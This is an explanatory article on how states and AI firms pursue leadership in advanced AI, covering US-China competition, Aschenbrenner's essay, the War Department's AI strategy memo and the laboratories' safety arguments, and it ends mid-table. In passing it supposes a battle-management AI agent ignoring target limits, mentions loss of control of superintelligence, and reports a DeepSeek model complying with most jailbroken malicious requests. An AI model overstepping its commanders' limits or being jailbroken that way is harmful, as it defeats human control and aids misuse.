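# Strategy for AI dominance: how states and firms pursue leadership in advanced AI, and the risks this creates

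## What is being contested, and by whom

Strategy for AI dominance covers plans and arguments about how a state or company might come to lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence, and whether it should try. The United States and China are the main contenders, and a few American and Chinese companies build almost all of the strongest systems. Political leaders describe the stakes as very high. The second Trump administration's National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future of military power", and Vladimir Putin warned in 2017 that whoever leads in AI would rule the world. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites both statements as conventional wisdom before arguing for restraint. It is much less clear what the leader would gain. According to Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, none of the governments and firms involved has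 a clear vision of what "winning" looks like.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running these models requires compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Strategists focus more on compute than on data or talent because it is physical and scarce, so a government can count it, subsidise it or stop its export.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary enough that two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may only disagree about the word. Superintelligence goes further: AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It remains hypothetical, and Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports a split over its prospects. Many leaders of the frontier laboratories expect progress that could bring it within three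 to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which makes its documents easy to misread.)

A research feedback loop occurs when AI speeds up the research that makes better AI. In its extreme form, an intelligence explosion, each generation of models would design the next so quickly that a decade of progress might fit into a year. If the loop runs fast, a lead of a few months could widen before anyone else catches up, giving its holder enough superiority to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. If the loop runs slowly or stalls, a lead in AI is worth roughly as much as a lead in any other important industry.

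### Three contests under one name

The phrase "the AI race" covers at least three contests, with different entrants and different prizes.

Companies compete for customers and for capability. A better model brings in revenue, which pays for the compute to train the next one. The closest rivals are often in the same country. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which Segal considers the largest engines of AI innovation, are all American. Capability does not always bring paying customers, however. Most Chinese developers release their best models for anyone to download. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts that this has made the models popular everywhere, including in the United States, but is a hard way to make money.

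States compete for economic and technological power. A government wants its industries to grow faster than a rival's, its firms to control inputs that others need, and foreign countries to build on its systems. It can make progress on these aims without having the best model. A country that uses slightly older AI in every factory and hospital might gain more than one that invents the newest system but uses it little.

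Armies compete to field AI, which requires procurement, testing and training as well as invention. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, describes provisions that both armed services committees in Congress wrote into the 2026 defence bill, directing the Secretary of War to integrate commercial AI. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, technologies with both civilian and military uses, including AI, pass quickly to the People's Liberation Army.

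A player's interests in one contest can conflict with its interests in another. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Segal points out that American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran at the time.

Treating these contests as one also leads to bad inferences. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people who fear China is winning confuse the inputs of AI (talent, electricity, data) with its uses (sales, downloads, adoption), then treat a Chinese strength in any of them as a threat to the American lead in models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry accounts for almost two thirds of Chinese consumption, and more power cannot make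 up for the advanced chips China lacks. Qian is concerned with the near term, when the United States might choose to slow down. If China learned to make those chips over the next ten years, its electricity could matter much more.

### A finishing line, or none

A sprint has a finishing line, and second place may be worth nothing, so each runner has reason to use all their energy before reaching it. In an arms race, two or more states build up their forces in response to each other, with no finishing line. They compete for relative standing, and any lead one state gains can be eroded by the other the next year.

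Whether AI is a race with a finishing line or an open-ended contest depends on whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". His reasoning fits a race with a finishing line close ahead, where losing a month could mean losing everything. In an open-ended contest, a lost month sets a country back by about a month, and endurance matters more: the industrial base, the supply of engineers and the public's willingness to keep paying. The commercial contest has no obvious finish, and neither does the military one as long as each side can answer the other's new weapons, so the case for a finishing line rests on superintelligence.

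States can fall into an arms race without wanting one. International-relations scholars explain this with the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind and the first state ends up no more secure. The naval race between Britain and Germany from 1897 to 1914 is a standard example. German leaders presented their new battle fleet as protection for trade and a deterrent to attack. Britain, an island that imported much of its food, could not treat a large fleet across the North Sea as harmless, whatever Berlin intended, and built more ships. Germans then took the British shipbuilding as a sign that Germany needed the fleet. Historians still argue over how defensive the German aims were, and the British could not be sure at the time either, because a battleship looks the same from outside whether it is meant for defence or attack.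 It is even harder for an outsider to tell what a data centre is for.

Scholars disagree about whether arms races make war more likely. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many arms races wasted money, damaged relations and raised the chance of war. He also argues that a state seeking only security can be right to join one, for instance when attack is easier than defence or when new technology makes its existing weapons obsolete.

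### The players

The United States is strongest in frontier models, compute and money, and private companies hold most of all three. *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Segal puts federal funding for non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The federal government can restrict exports, speed up permits and buy AI for its own agencies, but it does not own the laboratories.

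The measures available for comparison with China vary in reliability. Epoch AI estimates national shares of compute from customs records and domestic production data. For models, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index. The spending figures are the least reliable because they come second-hand from Heffernan (2026), *United States vs China*, on a financial news site.

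| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the Artificial Analysis index, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 points | Tom's Hardware |
| Share of the world's new AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic combined | six leading firms: about a tenth of the American pair's | Epoch AI |
| AI spending in 2026, Goldman Sachs projection | about $764 billion | about $102 billion | Heffernan |
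| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Heffernan |

Epoch AI's shares imply that the United States has about seven times China's compute, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly sixteen times, so the United States is ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. China has about 18 percent of the chips, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch data. That figure overstates China's position because it relies heavily on lower-performing chips. The gap in models is narrower, with most estimates putting Chinese developers six to nine months behind.

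China's AI comes from large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and from start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, though many now work in American laboratories. China is also good at building things, including power supply. Wang calls it an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". The Communist Party sets long-term direction for Chinese companies in a way the US government cannot, and Segal considers the stability of that relationship a competitive advantage.

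China's weak point is chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute worldwide as the American designer Nvidia in 2026. Inside China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least on rated performance, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* noted in April 2026. That is partly because official Nvidia exports to China had paused.

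No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Epoch AI tracks three critical components: the logic wafers that become processors, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging, and South Korean firms make most of the memory. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby also names ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and the British chip designer Arm. A country or firm that controls one of these steps may be able to slow down others, but it cannot win the lead that way.

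The government concerned may not be able to use the veto. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between supply chain positions held by a country's firms and those located on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including semiconductor assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a firm's headquarters nor a position's location alone establishes government control.

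The remaining contenders are what Segal calls middle AI powers: the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. They hope to hold an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, such as energy or data centres, and to gain as much from using AI as others do from inventing it. Segal doubts this will be enough if model development keeps demanding huge amounts of capital and energy. If the research feedback loop also takes hold, Segal expects they will never catch up.

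### Three uncertainties

Much of the disagreement over AI strategy is about facts that nobody knows yet. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) reduce those unknowns to three questions in their January *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government.

The first question is how far AI will advance. It may reach superintelligence that can improve itself, or it may stay "bounded and jagged", with progress hitting limits for an extended period and systems excelling at mathematics or coding while struggling with judgment or physical work. The second question is how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough. They might steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or use distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a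 stronger one. Copying would be hard if capability depends on hardware, expertise and data that a thief cannot take. The last question is whether China is trying to win at the frontier or is focusing on adoption because it expects to be able to imitate later.

The three questions have two possible answers each, which makes eight possible worlds, and the same policy can be sensible in one and useless in another. If superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as they can be enforced. They describe this world as something between an arms race and a space race. If AI is bounded, copying is easy and China is racing, they expect the same controls to bring less benefit and perhaps to hurt American efforts to spread American systems abroad. They advise planning for the most likely world while hedging against the worst.

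The scheme is a simplification, as Sullivan and Feldman admit. Each question has intermediate answers, and American conduct affects some of them: export controls make copying harder, and China's decision to race depends partly on what it sees the United States doing. It also has no separate question about whether people could control a superintelligence, though the essay treats loss of control as a serious risk and suggests a further axis, beneficial against dangerous, if superintelligence comes within reach. Five positions dominate the strategic debate, and each rests on its own answers:

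- Those who want to win outright assume that AI will go very far, that followers will struggle to copy the winner, and that China is racing, so that American restraint would only change who arrives first.
- Those who would hold a lead and spend it on safety also expect very powerful AI, but they need copying to be slow enough that the leader can ease off for some months without a racing China overtaking it.
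- Those who put wide use before being first assume that progress will stay bounded or that rivals will copy each advance quickly, and they tend to see China as a country already acting on that view.
- Those who would deter anyone from winning assume that superintelligence is within reach, that the loser could not copy it in time, and that China and the United States will each race for it unless the other threatens to sabotage the attempt.
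- Those who would slow down together assume that AI could go far enough to escape human control and that China would stop racing if the United States did, while easy copying cuts both ways for them, since it gives the two powers a shared danger to guard against and adds to the number of countries that would eventually have to join.

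## The case for winning outright

Advocates of winning outright believe that powerful AI is coming whatever any one country decides, so the choice left to a government is whether to get it before its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the argument in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He does not number his steps, but in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* they run as follows:

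1. Advanced AI converts into power: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage."
2. The first to reach it can pull away. If AI research speeds itself up, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive".
3. A rival will build it anyway. Once the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, it "has a clear path to being competitive".
4. That rival would use it badly. A dictator with superintelligence could end the threat of coups and revolts and make his rule permanent.
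5. So one's own side must be first, and clearly ahead: "The free world must prevail over the authoritarian powers in this race."

### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

The second step rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom set out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group, summarises his question as whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. In his historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A gap of that size matters little while progress is slow, but if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts its take-off shortly after the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

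According to *Superintelligence 28*, from the same reading group, Bostrom warned that competing projects might all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning, and he did not conclude that any country should race. He favoured collaboration, preferably starting before anyone knew who stood to gain most. He also proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

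The AI researcher Paul Christiano dissented in Grace's notes, arguing that new technologies usually spread and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This objection is weaker when applied to a country. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would need a far smaller jump, and Christiano allows that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or coalition. A decisive advantage is therefore more plausible in Aschenbrenner's contest between states than it was for Bostrom's small teams.

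Aschenbrenner's main illustration in *Situational Awareness* is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. A US-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could bring the same kind of superiority. He thinks such an advantage would defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

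The comparison with the Gulf War is loose, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and weeks of bombing had worn down its army before the ground war began. It also depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI fit ten years of weapons development into each calendar year, a two-year lead would be worth twenty years and the Gulf War would be a fair guide. The same lead would be worth four years if AI only doubled the pace.

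Aschenbrenner expected China to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". This view was less common in 2024, when China's best models at most matched those of second-tier American companies. China could already make chips comparable to those Nvidia had sold a few years earlier, and in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity generating capacity as the entire United States has. He thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could easily steal their key methods or even a finished model.

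If China can steal each American advance, faster work in America speeds up both countries and does not widen the lead. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem for his argument, and his most urgent demand is to "lock down the AI labs". He also wants a lead of about two years, because a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety. People who cite the essay as a reason to go faster tend to leave out these conditions.

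### From an essay to a policy

Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would become "the United States' most important national defense project", as quoted in Axios's summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might secure such an effort, credits his essay with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

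The Trump administration adopted the goal of AI dominance without a Manhattan Project-style program. An executive order from the start of Trump's second term made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, carries the heading "Winning the Race". On its opening page, Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

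*America's AI Action Plan* has three pillars, according to its official summary. The first is to speed up innovation, mainly by removing regulation and encouraging the use of AI. The second is to build data centres, chip factories and a bigger electricity grid. The third is to lead in international diplomacy and security by exporting American AI to allies, countering Chinese influence in international bodies and enforcing export controls more strictly. For safety, the first pillar includes investment in making AI systems easier to interpret and control, and the third includes testing frontier models for national security risks.

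The White House and Aschenbrenner mean different things by winning. Aschenbrenner is concerned with who gets superintelligence first. The administration also wants the most powerful systems, but its *AI Action Plan* website says the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will win, because it will set global standards and collect the economic benefits. This is closer to winning a market, which explains the order Trump signed that July to promote exports of the American "AI technology stack", a package of chips, data centres, models and applications. Aschenbrenner had warned against building large computing clusters in "dictatorships that offer easy money", but if the goal is market share, a cluster abroad that runs on American chips and models is a gain.

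Companies liked the plan. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the chip designer Arm welcomes the promotion of exports, and Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, praises the "clear" mission to win the race by removing roadblocks. These firms wanted fewer rules and more customers, which helps to explain why the security argument spread so widely but is no evidence that it is right.

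The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is building the American Science and Security Platform, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data so that researchers can use them to train AI. The mission is meant to speed up science in general. It leaves the frontier AI laboratories in private hands, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the government to step in. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a personal blog post reviewing his forecasts, finds that they were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. It notes that the administration has loosened export controls and made commercial deals, although he expected it to tighten security.

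In September 2026, President Trump used the dominance argument to answer calls for a slowdown in AI development. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). His reply implied that coming second has no value, and he also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. A day later he posted that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A 'Sick Conspiracy'*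 (2026).

Trump repeated the position abroad. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected international oversight of AI and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", with the Department of Justice keeping watch (Mint, *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he was a little more cautious, saying that the technology has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", but he still opposed any global regulation (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

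The Straits Times's *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* describes a split in the US government between officials who want stronger safety measures and others who fear that rules would stifle innovation. The article calls the President's June order on AI cybersecurity "largely toothless" and says officials were wary of undercutting the US lead over China.

### The War Department's memo

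Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, went furthest in turning the argument into orders. (The administration began using the name Department of War for the Defense Department in 2025.) On 9 January 2026 he issued an AI strategy that the law firm behind Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes to contractors as one of three coordinated memos. In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Hegseth describes military AI as a race with no end in sight, in which "speed wins". He wants an "AI-first" fighting force, and most of the six pages concern how quickly people must act:

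- The department must be able to field the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose a supplier.
- Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" each get a single accountable leader, who must report progress every month and show a first demonstration within six months. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million staff.
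- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. An office that refuses the Chief Digital and AI Office access to its data must justify the refusal within seven days.
- Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, which put the deadline in early July 2026.
- Officials must review the funding of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

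Under the contract rule, a company that forbids some lawful military uses would have to drop the restriction or lose the work. Anthropic sought such restrictions in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Hegseth also tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. An imperfectly aligned battle-management agent might pursue its objective in a way the commander never wanted, or ignore a limit on which targets it may choose. If Hegseth uses the word in this sense, he accepts that some military AI will behave in unintended ways, because he considers moving too slowly more dangerous.

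In an office, though, alignment can mean that departments agree and their policies match. Hegseth uses the verb this way elsewhere in the memo, where he calls the strategy "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and requires existing guidance to align with his directives. The sentence about risk also comes in a paragraph on cycle times and adoption rates. Two paragraphs later he attacks "equities", Pentagon jargon for the interests that different offices have in a decision. On this reading, he is telling people to go ahead before everyone has signed off.

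The technical meaning seems more natural in a document about AI models, but the memo is not explicit. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because some of the offices whose agreement might hold up a new system are the ones that test and certify it, and Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where blockers must be removed. He orders measurements of deployment speed, usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models but, at least in the unclassified text, not of errors or unintended behaviour.

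Hegseth does not abolish testing, and his board cannot waive a law. Congress was also pushing for more oversight. According to INSS, both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill called for AI governance frameworks and for teams to oversee and assess models.

Aschenbrenner's argument does not by itself justify these orders. Hegseth describes a race to put AI to use, largely with commercial models that are already public, so the advantage has to come from fitting them into the armed forces faster than an enemy can. The 30-day rule is justified only if a month's delay would do more harm than another month of testing would prevent. Hegseth asserts that it would but doesn't estimate either harm.

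### What the conclusion needs

Even if the four premises are true, the conclusion requires further assumptions. The winner must be able to control what it builds. Trying harder must improve a competitor's chances of winning, which it may not do if the rival steals the results or speeds up in response. The winner must also use its power better than the rival would, and there must be no workable agreement under which both sides hold back.

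A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these points matter. Suppose victory for one's own side is worth 1 and losing control of AI is worth 0. Racing gives an 80 percent chance of beating the rival, but a 20 percent chance that whoever wins loses control. Holding back lowers the chance of losing control to 10 percent, but it also lowers the chance of winning to 50 percent if the rival keeps racing. Each score below is the chance of keeping control multiplied by the average value of the two possible victories, weighted by how likely each is.

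| Assumption about the rival | Score for racing | Score for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Its victory is worth 0.2, and it races regardless | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Its victory is worth 0.7, and it races regardless | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Its victory is worth 0.2, but it would hold back too, leaving one's own chance of winning at 80 percent | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Racing is clearly the better choice only in the first row, where a Chinese victory would be very bad and China would race whatever the United States did. Both conditions are judgements about China that cannot be settled by measuring chips or models. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Communist Party's intentions. He bases his case on its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, and on the danger of letting any government lock in its own values. That danger would remain if the winner were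 American, which is why he hopes the US constitutional tradition would restrain it.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. A later date would not refute the case for winning outright, but it would remove much of the urgency and leave more time for alternatives. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself, because advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect other options. Even if the paper is right only about the risks, the first row of the table could change. With the other figures held fixed, racing loses its advantage there once the chance that it leads to a loss of control reaches about 36 percent.

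Advocates of dominance reply that restraint by one side simply gives the other the lead. Trump made this point when he answered Amodei's call for a slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a similar one to the Associated Press, accepting the need for "some guardrails" but saying he did not want the country to lose its edge. Aschenbrenner argues the point more carefully in *Situational Awareness*. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see what it could gain by cheating. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s could survive some cheating because each side kept thousands of warheads, and a few more would not have changed the balance. If a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, one secret programme could upset the balance.

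This is a good argument against stopping alone for a long time, but it applies less clearly to a short pause. The effect of a pause depends on the size of the American lead, which is uncertain. If the United States is six to nine months ahead, as David Sacks has claimed, it would still be ahead after a three-month pause, but the same pause would erase a three-month lead. Amodei wanted regulation that would slow all the American frontier companies at once, along with international coordination, not a unilateral American stop. To reject that proposal, an advocate of dominance has to show either that China would refuse any enforceable deal or that the American lead is too small to give up any of it for safety. Aschenbrenner claims that China would refuse such a deal until one side has clearly won. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise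 not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on dangerous uses of AI.

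## The case for leading in order to make AI safe

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite the dangers of powerful AI as part of their reason for building it. Like the advocates of winning outright, they assume that someone will build it soon whatever any one developer decides. They conclude that careful developers should be at the front, where they can study the most capable models, set habits that the rest of the industry copies, and use some of their lead to slow down when the danger becomes acute.

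### The laboratories' reasons

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to making AGI safe and says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to do so, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also worries that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

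Joining a race to make it safer could push the leader to hurry, but OpenAI's promise would remove that pressure if it were in second place and stepped aside near the end. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values were good enough, and it would have to make a forecast about AGI that its own staff might dispute. A firm in second place also has strong reason to think it could still come first.

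OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, adding that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. In April 2026 it published new principles that omit the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. The Charter page still carried the clause in June, so its status is unclear. Sam Altman hinted at the new thinking on his blog that April, writing that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. This differs from leading for safety's sake, since a developer that shares its advances quickly has less of a lead to use for safety. OpenAI had already removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

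The fullest version of the research argument is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic gives four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models:

- The most serious problems may only appear in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods only work on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow written principles, and debate between AI systems.
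- Researchers want to make future models safe, so they need to know how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic admits that this strategy involves a "difficult trade-off". Safety-minded developers might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, but if they are too cautious they will only study models far behind the frontier.

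The strategy's value depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Anthropic describes three possibilities. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, it matters less who leads. If safety is difficult but solvable, a careful laboratory at the front could make a large difference, and Anthropic expects to contribute most in this case. If safety is essentially unsolvable, Anthropic's job is to prove that and "sound the alarm" so that others stop. The research then helps only if rivals and governments believe the warning.

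Of the four reasons, only slowing down at the critical moment requires a laboratory to have a real lead. A close second could do almost the same experiments, and a laboratory can influence industry habits without leading if it is important enough for others to copy.

Anthropic's founders call their plan for influencing others a "race to the top". According to TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*, a summary of a talk by the co-founders, customers dislike models that invent facts or that users can easily trick into misbehaving, so a safer product puts pressure on competitors to match it. The main example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which publicly commits the company to tighten security and restrict deployment as tests show that models have become more dangerous. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first company to have such a policy, and other laboratories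 later adopted similar frameworks.

There is some evidence that firms copy each other's safety practices, but customers mainly have a commercial reason to pay for safety that benefits them. A bank will pay more for a model that does not make things up, but it has much less reason to pay for a lower chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

### The entente of democracies

Amodei applied the argument to states in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. It would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority while offering to share the benefits with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. He compared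 the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to "fight a superior foe". He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The commentator Richard North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei’s 2024 essay, “Machines of Loving Grace”*, doubts that superiority would achieve this. He argues that bad actors could do great damage with primitive AI, and that authoritarian governments are good at controlling the airwaves and handsets through which foreign ideas would arrive. Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". However, according to The Decoder's summary of his January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence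 of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) turns the idea into policy proposals and describes two futures. ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted that the paper appeared on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to China.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls. Chinese laboratories can no longer smuggle in chips, rent restricted chips in foreign data centres or distil American models on a large scale. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China does not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules.

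In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and because China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, the balance of power shifts in its favour. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI systems across poorer countries.

Anthropic expects the close contest to be worse for safety because firms in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argues that China's safety practices are weaker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This finding concerns misuse and doesn't show whether either country's developers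 could control a much more capable system.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses Anthropic of holding its beliefs about China like religious doctrine and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would weaken its Chinese competitors. Its forecast could still be right, but its safety case has a gap. In the good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody has yet given up much of it to slow down. The frontier is shared by "a small number" of American laboratories, which may be as close to one another as ever.

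### How much safety a lead can buy

A developer can delay for safety only as long as its nearest rival needs to catch up. Suppose firm A is six months ahead of firm B and a year ahead of everyone else. A can stop improving its models for up to six months, work on safety, and still be in front when it resumes. If firm C then appears three weeks behind A, the buffer falls to three weeks, even though B and the others are as far behind as before. With several rivals, the buffer is the smallest of the leads:

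buffer = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

Here L₁ to Lₙ are A's leads, in months, over each rival that would not slow down too. A rival that would stop when A stops is left out of the calculation. OpenAI's promise to step aside would have removed OpenAI from a careful leader's calculation in this way.

Slowing down gradually lets a developer do no more safety work before it loses its lead than stopping completely would. If A moves a share *s* of its effort from capability to safety, and its progress falls in proportion, its lead shrinks by *s* months every month and lasts L/*s* months. If A diverts a quarter of its effort, a six-month lead lasts two years, but the safety work done in that time equals only six months of full effort. Safety work that also improves the product is an exception. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models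 both better behaved and more useful, so it probably reduced its developers' lead little or not at all.

More competitors usually mean a smaller buffer. If each rival is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twelve months behind, independently of the others, the nearest of *n* rivals will be 12/(*n* + 1) months behind on average. That is six months with one rival, three with three, and two with five.

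In practice, leads have become short. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

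The seven-week figure counts models rather than firms, and OpenAI keeps its lead when it replaces its own top model with a better one. A closer measure of the buffer is the time a different firm needed to match the leader's score. The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table give the following intervals for four OpenAI models that held first place.

| Leading OpenAI model | First model from another firm to match it | Time taken |
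|---|---|---|
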